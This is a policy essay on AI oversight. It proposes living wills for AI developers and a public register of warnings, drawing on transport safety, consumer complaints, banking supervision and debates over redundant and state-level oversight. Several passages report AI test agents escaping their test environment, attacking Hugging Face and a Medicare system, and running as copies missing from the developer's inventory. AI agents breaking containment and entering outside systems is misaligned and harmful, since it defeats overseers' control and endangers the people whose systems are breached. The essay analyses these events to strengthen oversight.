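Officials may decide not to use even a credible plan. Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready for Credit Suisse when depositors were rapidly withdrawing their money in March 2023. They arranged for its rival UBS to buy it instead, because the finance minister and others feared that carrying out the plan would set off a wider crisis. The planning still helped, because it gave officials an alternative and had made the bank easier to break up. But nobody had been able to rehearse the failure of a global bank, so nobody could be confident how the plan would turn out.

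### A living will for an AI developer

An AI living will would explain how a developer could take a dangerous model out of use without causing a second emergency. It would need at least four parts:

1. An inventory of every running copy of the model, including those in internal tests, with the computers, accounts and passwords each can use.
2. A list of customers who would be in danger if the model stopped, such as hospitals, and the substitute each would switch to.
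3. The order in which the company would restrict, suspend and shut down the model, how long each step takes, and who may authorise it at any hour.
4. Arrangements for preserving logs and notifying anyone whose systems the model had entered.

Suppose a developer's plan says it can suspend every agent running on a model within four hours. The preparedness office calls and asks for a drill on the test agents. The company takes eleven hours because one research team has been running copies on a cloud account missing from the inventory. The office reports the fault and gives the company 90 days to correct it. If a second drill fails, a regulator bars the company from giving its agents access to outside networks until it passes, much as the banking agencies restricted Wells Fargo. This penalty would need a new law. The regulator should impose it instead of the preparedness office, so that companies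 have less reason to hide problems from the office.

The inventory would probably have been the most useful part in July 2026, when OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to conclude that the attacking agents were probably its own. A current list of running agents and their network connections could have shortened that search. But an agent that has escaped its test may be using computers that are not on the list, so the plan would also have to cover how the company would look for copies it did not know about.

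Developers can rehearse more of their plan than a bank can, because a bank cannot go bankrupt temporarily as a test. A developer can switch off a group of agents for an hour, see what breaks and switch them on again. A drill on a small group would still miss some of the problems of a full shutdown, when thousands of customers would need a substitute at once and might all turn to the same rival.

The plan would stop working once a developer published a model's weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. An open model's living will would have to be written before release and describe who would be exposed if the safeguards failed and what defenders would need by then. In Wasil and colleagues' third scenario, the company's own scientists disagreed before release about whether the safeguards would hold. If a rule had required the company to report that disagreement to the preparedness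 office, officials would have had several months to warn the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

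## A public register of warnings

A warning register is a public list of warnings and the replies to them. It would show when a warning had gone unanswered. Without one, if a company's scientists told a preparedness office that a new model's safeguards might fail, and the office did nothing, nobody outside would know. Each entry needs at least five fields: the warning, its date, the body that should answer it, the answer, and a status such as "awaiting reply" or "closed".

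### Registers, databases and hotlines

An incident database lists harms that have already happened and seldom names anyone who must act on them. A risk list, such as a government's national risk assessment, ranks dangers in general terms. A whistleblower channel receives specific warnings from inside an organisation, but it does so privately and is mainly meant to protect the person who uses it.

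If an OpenAI engineer had complained in June 2026 that the company's test environment was too weak to contain its agents, a whistleblower channel would have passed the complaint to an official. A risk list might already have mentioned loss of control over AI agents, without naming OpenAI. An incident database would have had nothing to record until the attack on Hugging Face in July. A register would have published the substance of the complaint in June, along with OpenAI's name and a space for its reply.

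The keeper of a register needs no power over the addressees, because the pressure to respond comes from its readers. An official who leaves the reply blank has to expect a journalist or a committee chair to notice, and one who dismisses the warning has to give a reason that events may prove wrong. Lawyers could also use the entries, since a company could hardly claim it had no notice of an accident that an entry had described. The register therefore puts less pressure on addressees who have few readers able to make trouble for them.

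### AI lists without an addressee

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes harms and near harms from AI systems, and people review each case before adding it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that collects cases from news reports. A monitor that relies on the news could not have listed the Medicare breach before Australia's prime minister announced it.

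The OECD has also designed a standard form for reporting incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 items from a list of 88 and makes seven compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date and the developer's name are optional. The form covers "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm, so people can use it to report early warnings.

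None of the form's 29 items is for an addressee, a reply or a status. The closest is an optional note of "action(s) taken". Perset and colleagues left each country to decide how to respond, which probably made the form easier for governments to accept. But the OECD's portal on product recalls, one of the models for the form, includes the action chosen in response to each alert.

Other public sources have similar gaps. Because California's yearly summaries are anonymous, readers will not be able to match a warning to a company or to an official's response. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by more than 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on AI risks for policymakers worldwide. It does not recommend particular policies, so governments have no specific proposals to respond to.

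| Source | Covers dangers before harm? | Named addressee | Reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Near harms | No | No | No |
| OECD monitor | Hazards in the news | No | No | No |
| OECD reporting form | Hazards | No | Optional note of action taken | No |
| California's yearly summaries | Little | No | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Yes, in general terms | Policymakers in general | No | No |

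A register could easily include a column for who should receive each warning, but its keeper would sometimes struggle to fill it in. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for when a country should escalate an AI incident internationally. A register's keeper would have had to decide whether the warning from the Medicare breach belonged to Australia, the United States or both.

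### Transport safety recommendations

The closest thing to a working register belongs to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. It cannot order anyone to follow its advice. But 49 U.S.C. § 1135 requires the transportation secretary to answer each of its recommendations in writing within 90 days and state whether he will adopt all, part or none of it, with a timetable for whatever he adopts and reasons for whatever he refuses. The Board must put the recommendations and replies in a free public database.

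Each recommendation starts with the status "Open–Await Response", so a missing reply is visible from the first day. The Board's members decide whether the reply is acceptable. In one case, the Board asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to define "aerial work" in its regulations, to stop operators from exploiting an exception. The FAA replied that its guidance to inspectors was enough. The Board disagreed and closed the matter as "unacceptable action". The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* prints the recommendation, the reply and the Board's verdict side by side, a layout an AI register could copy.

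Recipients have consistently accepted a little over 80% of the Board's safety recommendations. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives rates of 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008. ISHN's *NTSB closes 8 safety recommendations* (2019) reported that recipients had acted favourably on more than 80% of over 14,900 recommendations.

That figure flatters the recipients a little. An archived NTSB table covers the 6,640 recommendations that Transportation Department agencies had received by January 2009 and gives a rate of 81.72%. The counts in the table reproduce that rate as follows:

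- Closed with acceptable action: 4,481
- Still open, with an acceptable reply: 419
- Closed with unacceptable action, or open with an unacceptable reply: 972 + 124 = 1,096
- Acceptance rate: (4,481 + 419) ÷ (4,481 + 419 + 1,096) = 81.72%

The rate includes promised action as well as completed action, and it excludes recommendations that the Board withdrew, replaced or found no longer relevant. Acceptable action was completed on 67% of all recommendations issued, which is still a high proportion for a body that cannot give orders. Publicity may not fully explain this, because the recommendations are specific and usually follow an accident, and agencies might have adopted many of them without it.

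Agencies can also avoid a bad mark by leaving a recommendation open. In 2025 the Board closed 43 recommendations to the department's agencies and the Coast Guard, 36 of them as acceptable. At the end of the year, another 197 were open with replies the Board considered unacceptable. The highway safety regulator had 62 of these and the FAA 60. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* describes aviation recommendations that go unresolved for years while agencies debate whether the safety benefits outweigh the costs.

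Railways show how little publicity can achieve against a determined industry. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), student journalists at the University of Maryland, report that the Federal Railroad Administration had fully implemented five of the 81 recommendations it received from 2015 to 2024. Some were recent, and closing a recommendation usually takes several years, but its implementation rate was the lowest in the department. The agency told the journalists that it was acting, or planned to act, on more than 70% of its 102 open recommendations.

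After a derailment in Kentucky in 1980, the Board asked the agency to limit how worn a rail could be before a railway had to replace it, but the agency set no limit. In 2021 a passenger train derailed on worn track in Montana, killing three people, and investigators found that such a limit would have forced the railway to replace that rail. The Board repeated its request in July 2023. A month later the agency replied that it "welcomes and will consider all recommendations" that would save lives. The reply met the deadline but didn't say whether the agency would set the limit.

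Automatic train control took even longer. The Board first asked the agency to study it in 1970. Congress made the technology mandatory in 2008, a month after a collision in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing it in 2020. By the Board's count, more than 300 people had died in accidents that train control would have prevented. Railways blamed the technology's complexity, a fair excuse in the early decades but a weaker one after 2008, when the industry lobbied for more time.

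Publicity works best for narrow requests made soon after a disaster. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that March, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. In January 2026 the NTSB added 50 broader ones. Six months later its chair complained that the country was no closer to fixing many of the problems, though she credited Congress with significant steps.

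An order from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), dated 28 July, has since cut the time for answering urgent recommendations to 30 days and required each agency to meet the Board's staff at least quarterly. For the third possible answer, which the law calls a refusal, the order instead tells agencies to "identify barriers" to adoption and explain them. Officials may find it easier to admit to a barrier than to a refusal, so their explanations may be more honest. But a reader counting refusals would find fewer, which is a reason for the register's keeper, rather than the addressee, to assign the status.

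### Consumer complaints

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint database puts pressure on companies instead of agencies. The Bureau sends each complaint to the company, which normally has 15 days to respond. The public can see the company's name, the subject of the complaint, the type of response and whether it came on time. Since 2015 the database has also included customers' own descriptions of their problems, beginning with more than 7,700, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Makes Nearly 8,000 Consumer Complaints Public* (2015).

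The Bureau screens complaints before publishing them. It withholds a complaint if the bank cannot verify that the person was a customer, and it merges duplicates, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* (2020) explains.

Customers seem to have used the information. After the Bureau began publishing mortgage complaints in 2013, Dou and Roh found in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, mortgage applications fell more at banks with more complaints in the local market. The effect was stronger where borrowers were more sophisticated, where more lenders competed, and where the complaints were more severe. Unusually high complaint numbers at a bank also returned to normal faster than before. Public Citizen's *Study finds CFPB complaint database affects mortgage approval rates–of rival banks* reproduces the summary of a paper which found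 that competing banks raised their approval rates more in places with many complaints about banks under the Bureau's supervision.

These findings come from comparing banks, not from an experiment, but they are consistent with borrowers leaving lenders that had bad records. An AI register might affect developers similarly, because a hospital or bank that buys a model can often switch to another. It would have less effect on the agencies that receive warnings, since a citizen who dislikes how the Commerce Department handled a report cannot switch to a competing agency.

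The database also has a weak legal basis. The 2010 reform law neither requires nor forbids the Bureau to publish complaints, law professors pointed out in Inside Mortgage Finance's *CFPB Doesn't Have to Make Consumer Complaints Public* (2018). The Bureau's acting director was then questioning whether to keep the database public. It stayed public, but a register like this could be closed if its keeper no longer wants to publish it, just as a president can empty an office.

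### Public warnings that changed little

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) already published something like a register before 2008. Its staff assessed each member country's economy, usually every year, and the published reports generally included the government's views. Each assessment therefore had a date, an addressee and a kind of reply.

These reports mostly lacked warnings. In its *Progress Report to the IMFC* (2011), the IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that the Fund "fell short in warning member countries" about the dangers building up between 2004 and 2007. In its evaluation, the office blamed groupthink and a belief that large, rich economies were unlikely to suffer a major financial crisis. Raghuram Rajan was the Fund's chief economist when he presented his 2005 paper on bankers' pay, but the paper had little visible influence on the Fund's assessments.

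Better publicity would not have fixed this, because the people writing the entries did not believe in the danger. A register would need to accept warnings from outsiders and from dissenting staff, under their own names if their employer disagreed. Rajan's paper could then have appeared as a warning addressed to the Federal Reserve, whatever the Fund's official view was.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (September 2019) did contain a clear warning. It called for seven urgent actions, but addressed them to the world's leaders as a group. According to a summary of the same title by NACCHO, the association of American local health departments, the Board blamed "a cycle of panic and neglect" for the fate of earlier panels' advice. The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reported that the Board was making the same complaint two years later about the response to COVID-19.

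Naming each government might have helped somewhat. A list showing which of nearly 200 countries had committed to appointing the national coordinator requested would have given local journalists a story about their own government. But the first cases came so soon afterwards that even governments that committed promptly would have had little time to add staff or supplies.

WHO's declaration of 30 January 2020 had most of the features of a register entry, but it lacked a reply from countries that did too little. The International Health Regulations require a country that restricts travel or trade much more than WHO recommends to report the measure and its reasons within 48 hours. By 27 February, 38 countries had reported such measures. Countries did not have to explain a failure to expand testing that month.

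Under a matching rule, every government would have been asked what it had done about testing, contact tracing and supplies, and WHO would have published the answers by the middle of February. Some governments would have sent vague reassurances, as the American railway regulator did. Others would have had to admit to their voters that they had not started, while South Korea's entry showed what was possible.

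### Runs, attackers and too many warnings

Publishing a warning can cause the disaster it describes. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, raised most of its money in financial markets rather than from savers. The markets stopped lending to it in August 2007, and it turned to the Bank of England for support. The BBC reported this on the evening of 13 September, before the official announcement. The next morning savers queued outside its branches, in the first run on a British bank in more than a century. They withdrew more than £4 billion within days and stopped only when the government guaranteed their deposits on 17 September. Withdrawing money was rational, because deposit insurance then covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000.

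A public entry about Northern Rock in August 2007 would probably have started the run a few weeks earlier. But the company's dependence on market funding had been visible for years, and an entry in 2006 would have given it time to change. The Bank of England warned in April 2007 that British lenders were relying more on market funding, but it named no lender, so none had to respond. The objection that a public warning could start a run is therefore stronger against publishing in the last weeks before a failure than against publishing earlier.

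AI developers are also less exposed to runs than banks. Their customers usually lose nothing by waiting to leave, whereas the last depositors to leave a failing bank may lose their savings. Investors could react badly, and Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell its shares to the public. But investors who sell shares to one another do not take cash out of the company, as depositors do when they withdraw money from a bank.

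A second objection is that an entry can show attackers where to strike. This risk is serious when nobody has repaired the flaw, but computer security has long dealt with the same problem. Researchers commonly tell the software maker first and publish later, often after 90 days. Since 2021 CISA has also published a catalogue of flaws that attackers are already using, with a deadline for federal civilian agencies to fix each one. Publishing those flaws informs many more defenders than attackers. The comparison fails when an AI flaw cannot be repaired. If a model with public weights can help someone make a weapon, publishing the method would be unsafe even after a delay.

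Frequent warnings also become less effective. The US Department of Homeland Security ran a colour-coded terrorism alert from 2002 to 2011, and the national alert never fell below yellow, the middle of five levels. People had no reason to behave differently under a warning that never ended. Each alert in the replacement system has an expiry date.

An AI register could set a threshold for entries and merge repeated warnings, as the complaint database does. If one office received 1,000 reports a year and flagged about 54, as in the earlier calculation, only those 54 might need entries. The keeper could also highlight a few warnings each year, as the NTSB did with its Most Wanted List. Each issue on that list had to be based on at least one open recommendation, according to GAO's *National Transportation Safety Board* (2020). GAO thought the Board should explain its choices in more detail.

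Closed entries would also help with warning fatigue. If the keeper marked each one "borne out", "not borne out" or "unclear", readers could see how often a particular sender had been right. Officials could then use that rate in the break-even calculation for an expensive response.

### Delay and redaction

The keeper could hold warnings in confidence at first and publish them later. American banks that borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending window worry that the news would frighten their customers, so under the 2010 reform law the central bank publishes their names about two years later. By then the news is unlikely to cause a run, but historians and legislators can still learn who needed help.

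Two years would be too long for AI, where a model may be obsolete within one. Under a more suitable rule, the register would publish the recipient, date and general subject of a warning at once, and withhold technical details until the recipient fixed the flaw or 90 days passed. For dangers that cannot be fixed, such as a model's knowledge of pathogens, those details would stay secret, but readers would still see that someone had raised a biological risk with a named company and whether the company had answered.

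Some entries would have to stay entirely secret for a while, because even the addressee's name could do harm. Officials could abuse this exception to hide their own inaction. Three limits would make that harder: a maximum delay set by law, a copy of each sealed entry for a congressional committee, and a published count of sealed entries. The European Systemic Risk Board keeps a warning private unless its members vote to publish it. For AI, it would be better to publish warnings by default and require officials to justify each secret.

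### An entry for the Hugging Face attack

Suppose a register had existed in July 2026 and its keeper had opened an entry on 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that the attacking agents were probably its own. The events and documents below are real, but the questions and deadlines are invented. The deadlines are based on the Transportation Department's 30 days for urgent recommendations. The entry's number follows the pattern in NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions*, which combines a letter for the type of transport with the year, except that here the letter is C, for control.

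| Field | Entry C-26-1, as it might read on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warning | AI agents under test can break out and attack outside systems without instructions. Another developer's agents could do the same to a hospital or a bank. |
| Evidence | Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July; OpenAI's technical report of August |
| Dates | Attack, 11–13 July; victim's disclosure, 16 July; developer's attribution, 20 July |
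| Addressee 1 | OpenAI |
| Questions | What now stops test agents from reaching outside networks? Which other outside systems have they entered? |
| Reply due | 19 August |
| Reply | Technical report published in August. The Medicare breach, which the company had documented by 12 August, became public on 24 September. |
| Status | Open, second answer late |
| Addressee 2 | CISA |
| Question | Should other developers search their records for similar break-ins, and who will check that they have? |
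| Reply due | 19 August |
| Reply | Voluntary guidance with NIST and the NSA, 16 October |
| Status | Open, reply partial and 58 days late |
| Withheld | Details of any unrepaired flaw, until its repair or 18 October at the latest |

The entry lists several dates because delays can occur at different points. Hoefer finds at least three separate periods in the case of the false tip to Philadelphia's police, and a single "date of incident" would not show which was longest.

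The second question to OpenAI would have mattered most. A full answer by the due date would have revealed the Medicare breach as early as Moran's seven-day rule would have. OpenAI could have replied that it was still checking the facts, as it later told the Australians, and the keeper could not have forced it to say more. But OpenAI would have had to give that reply in writing in August, to a direct question about other systems, a week after its own staff had documented one.

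The keeper could also have opened the entry on 16 July, when nobody knew whose agents had attacked. It would then have asked all frontier developers to search their own logs and reply. A developer with nothing to report could have answered in a sentence, and one that left its reply blank would have drawn attention.

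## One owner or several

The invented register entry for the Hugging Face attack was addressed to both OpenAI and CISA, because neither could be relied on to answer it properly alone. Most designs for AI warnings assume that one clearly named owner works better than several. Scholars of public administration have debated that assumption since the 1960s, and the pandemic and the financial crisis offer conflicting evidence on it.

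### Landau's case for overlap

In 1969 Martin Landau, an American political scientist, argued against the belief that government should never do the same job twice. His article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* opens with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau argued that airliners are reliable because they have several ways to perform each essential function.

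Government reformers usually want one office for each task and no overlap, which only works if every office is extremely reliable. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military purchasing that quotes Landau at length, shows that a process with 100 steps that each work 99% of the time succeeds only 37% of the time. Backups have the opposite effect. If one unit fails with probability *q*, then *n* independent units all fail with probability *qⁿ*, so a few mediocre units can form a dependable group.

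Overlap also exposes mistakes that a single office would not notice. Acquisition Talk's example is the Pentagon, which paid more than $400 million on average for a rocket launch and had little reason to think that was too much until SpaceX offered one for under $100 million. Similarly, if two agencies read the same AI incident report and disagreed, someone would have to find out why.

### Sagan's objection

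Landau's formula assumes that the units fail for unrelated reasons. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan explained why their failures are often related. He was writing after the attacks of September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at nuclear plants.

An extra unit can introduce a fault that disables all the others, which engineers call a common-mode error. A spare engine protects an aircraft if another one stops, but it could also catch fire and bring the aircraft down. Similarly, each new guard could be working for terrorists. Sagan added that people who know others are also keeping watch tend to watch less carefully ("social shirking"), and that an organisation that feels well protected may take bigger risks ("overcompensation").

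All of this could happen with AI warnings. Every office that holds confidential details of a model's weaknesses is another place a spy could steal them from. An official who knows that five other agencies have the same report may put off acting on it. A developer might run riskier tests because an outside auditor has approved its controls.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tests Sagan's ideas on a computer model of a guard force because data on real guards are scarce. In the model, security rose at first as managers hired more guards, then fell because the managers' capacity to supervise stayed the same and more infiltrators got in. Shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not reverse the gains, but it left the force more exposed to an insider. The results depend on assumed rates, so they show that Sagan's argument is coherent but not how often backups backfire.

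Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, worked out when shirking alone would make a team worse than one person at catching an error. Each member chooses how hard to look, and everyone suffers the same punishment if they all miss the error. Adding a member always makes the others look less hard. The team still improves if a small cut in effort relieves most of the strain, because each person then cuts back only a little, but it gets worse if people have to cut back a great deal before the job feels easier.

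Matthew Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that Sagan's arguments prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. As Sagan acknowledged, they do not show that more guards would fail to help.

Agencies also differ from guards because they have policy aims of their own. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task, when those agencies may not share the leader's aims. Having several agencies is most useful when none of them shares those aims. If one already does, adding others may just lead it to make less effort. Congress was closer to the first case in 1994, when it gave a broad power over mortgages to a Federal Reserve that was reluctant to use it. A second agency with the same power might have written the rule sooner.

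### What a second watcher is worth

Suppose that one agency misses 20% of serious warnings, and Congress considers adding another.

| Who is watching | Calculation | Serious warnings missed |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 0.20 | 20% |
| Two agencies that fail independently | 0.20 × 0.20 | 4% |
| Two agencies, each less careful because of the other | 0.40 × 0.40 | 16% |
| Two less careful agencies that misread the same report | 0.40 | 40% |

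These rates are assumptions, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. Agencies would have to become much less careful to cancel the benefit of having a second one. If one careful agency misses 20% of warnings, two independent agencies do better until each misses about 45%, the square root of 20%.

The damage is greater when both agencies rely on the same report. If a company describes a break-in by its AI agent as a configuration problem, both may file it as a software fault. The second agency then catches nothing the first missed, and the public is left with the miss rate of one careless agency, which is twice that of the single careful agency it had before.

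More agencies would not solve this. NASA's *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* gives the general rule that backups cannot push the total failure rate below the rate of failures with a shared cause. Suppose that half of the single agency's misses came from incidents that the company never reported. A second independent agency would cut the miss rate from 20% to about 11%, and a third to about 10%, but no number of agencies could get it below 10%.

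Overlap also increases false alarms. In the earlier example, one office wrongly flagged 5% of the 995 less serious reports, or about 50 a year. If a second office also read every report and either could raise the alarm, they would wrongly flag about 97. Only about 5% of flagged reports would then be grave, barely above the 4% at which the example's $200 million response broke even.

### One test for the whole country

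In early February 2020 the United States had one authorised coronavirus test. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made it and sent kits to about a hundred state and local laboratories, many of which could not get part of the kit to work. Adding more laboratories would not have made testing more reliable, because they all used the same kit. Hospitals and universities could have used tests of their own, but they needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first.

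The Seattle Flu Study was collecting nasal swabs from local people with respiratory symptoms. Helen Chu, an infectious disease specialist who helped lead the study, asked officials whether the researchers could test the swabs for the coronavirus. Sheri Fink and Mike Baker reported in the New York Times in March 2020 that officials refused because the laboratory was not certified to give results to patients and the volunteers had agreed only to research on flu. The researchers began testing anyway on 25 February. Within days they found the virus in a teenager who had not recently travelled. The virus's genes suggested that it had been spreading locally for weeks. Later studies dated the start of the outbreak somewhat later, but still before anyone detected it.

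The official system had found a similar case on 26 February, in a California woman with no known exposure. But her doctors had waited days for a test because she did not meet the CDC's criteria, which largely limited testing to people who had travelled to China or met a known patient. The Seattle researchers could test people who did not meet those criteria, but regulators soon told them to stop, citing certification and consent. Those requirements protect patients, so the objections were reasonable, but nobody had a quick way to weigh them against the danger of undetected spread.

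The FDA then made the opposite mistake when, on 16 March, it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without reviewing them first. Many unreliable tests reached the market, and on 4 May the agency again required companies to submit evidence. Having several suppliers was better than having one only if somebody checked their tests.

AI incidents in 2026 also reached the public by more than one route. Hugging Face reported the attack on its platform before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, and outside researchers found some other incidents before developers disclosed them. A system that accepted warnings only from developers would have lost those reports or received them later. But victims don't always notice breaches either. Nobody in the Australian government noticed the Medicare breach.

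### Lenders that chose their supervisor

American banks could choose their supervisor by choosing their licence. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, exchanged its national bank licence for a savings bank licence, which moved it from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision. The Washington Post reported in 2008 that the thrift office had presented itself to Countrywide's executives as the less antagonistic supervisor. The office depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, so it had reason to attract large ones.

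The switch also had a legitimate purpose. The Comptroller had supervised the bank and the Federal Reserve its parent company, and now one agency would supervise both. The switch cannot explain Countrywide's losses, because the company had already made most of its bad loans. But Countrywide was able to replace its supervisor in the last months of the boom, when a strict one would have been most useful.

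European rules required a supervisor for the whole of AIG, and European regulators accepted the US Office of Thrift Supervision in that role, which gave them less reason to examine the company themselves. John Reich, the office's director, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that even in September 2008 he had no idea how much AIG might owe on the credit default swaps it had sold.

Having several agencies supervise every lender is different from letting each lender choose its supervisor. Suppose three agencies miss 10%, 20% and 40% of dangerous practices. If all three inspected every lender and failed independently, together they would miss 0.8%. If each lender picked one agency, the reckless lenders would pick the weakest, which misses 40%.

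American banking had one real backup supervisor, the FDIC, which could examine banks that other agencies supervised because it would have to pay their depositors if they failed. When it sought more access to Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, the main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, resisted. The two agencies also argued in 2008 over how low to rate the bank, which failed that September in the largest bank failure in American history. A backup supervisor needs a right of access that the main supervisor cannot withhold.

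The bills in Congress would let AI developers choose some of their watchers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would each hire a licensed private firm to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The firms would compete for a handful of very rich clients, much as the thrift office did. To address this, the bill provides for a yearly GAO report on whether the firms are independent of the industry, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Having the government assign the firms would deal with the problem more directly. California's expert panel suggested that the state consider doing this for its own auditors.

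### Pre-empting state AI laws

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The outcome of the dispute over pre-emption will largely determine whether California, New York and other states can act as backups for a federal AI agency.

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would bar states for three years from making, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws would still apply to developers. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to affect California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill most. The effect on laws that cover both development and use is less clear. A state could probably regulate how companies offer chatbots to the public, but a rule requiring them to change a chatbot's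 training might be blocked.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the state laws by copying many of their requirements, but the draft does not distinguish federalizing from pre-emption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The three-year limit was a retreat from earlier plans. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November Donald Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). In December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in the same order threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president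 has no authority to cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

The White House has also opposed individual state bills. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate leader that a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, was "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

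Supporters of pre-emption say that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the association's president, told a panel in December 2026 that small businesses suffer most from inconsistent rules and might withdraw from some states. The complaint is fair for AI law in general but applies much less to incident reporting at the frontier, because the New York law borrows some of California's definitions, and the few companies that train models large enough for SB 53 to cover have the resources to fill in two or three forms.

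Opponents say states act when Congress does not. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying the draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling". In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year ban, warning that the technology industry would use it in court to strike down state measures. Fiefia, who signed the letter, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

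Carson's group found a timing problem in the FRONTIER Act, the draft's successor. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The ban would take effect at once and never expire, but the federal system of licensed auditors would take years to build. In the meantime, the country could have neither state nor federal audits.

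The state offices are seriously limited as backups. California's office depends mainly on reports from developers, as the federal office would, so neither would learn of an incident that the company had not discovered. That puts the states closer to the bottom row of the table than to the second. A state office adds much more when it has its own information. California has passed laws on independent verification and registering AI auditors, and its expert panel proposed independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to Random Length News. Pre-emption would do the most harm if it ended programmes like these.

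Finance provides a close precedent. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency ruled that national banks did not have to obey many state laws on mortgage lending, including new laws against abusive loans. The Comptroller argued that national banks needed uniform rules and made few of the worst loans. Lenders outside the office's authority made most subprime loans, so the ruling cannot explain much of the financial crisis. But it removed state oversight of the country's largest banks just as lending standards were falling.

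In 2010 Congress narrowed the exemption and made the new federal consumer finance rules a minimum that states could exceed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can decide whether a state law conflicts with them. Trahan's November 2026 outline would set a similar minimum for AI, but it leaves open who would judge whether a state law was weaker than the federal one. A federal minimum would not end the industry's complaint, because companies would still face different rules in different states. Butler responded that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would leave states little reason to add their own.

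### Many to warn, one to answer

The arguments for having several watchers rather than one owner mostly concern detecting danger, while those for a single owner mostly concern the response. A middle position would let anyone issue a warning but require one body to respond.

Suppose a developer reports 60% of its serious incidents, victims report 20% and outside researchers report 10%. If the three report independently, together they report 71% of incidents. An agency that misses 20% of the reports it receives would then deal with 57% of incidents, compared with 48% if only developers could report. A second, equally reliable agency that read the same reports independently would raise the figure to 68%, but with a single agency the public knows whom to blame for missed warnings.

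People who issue early warnings need a legal right to investigate. The Seattle researchers had the swabs and a working test but no permission to run it on them. An AI researcher might face a similar obstacle if testing a product breaks the company's terms of use, so a law would have to protect good-faith testing. Usually only the developer can see an agent's logs, so at least one outside watcher, probably an auditor, would need access to them.

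They also need a reason to look. In Cheng's model, people watch only because they share the punishment for a miss, so a body with nothing at stake would not watch. Victims already have a reason in their own losses, and researchers gain credit for a discovery. An auditor should risk losing its licence for missing an obvious danger. Lau and colleagues report that the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has promised to act as a "rapid-response body" that assesses the causes of AI failures, but its members would lose little if they missed one.

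The FRONTIER Act comes closest to this arrangement. Developers and auditors would send warnings to the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could ask for copies of developers' reports. But the secretary would have no deadline for answering, and if the secretary ignored a warning, the people who had detected the danger could do little except complain.

American environmental law gives the government the first right to act against a polluter, but lets citizens take over if it does nothing. Under the Clean Water Act, a citizen who discovers illegal pollution must first notify the polluter, the federal government and the state. If the government has not taken the polluter to court within 60 days, the citizen can sue.

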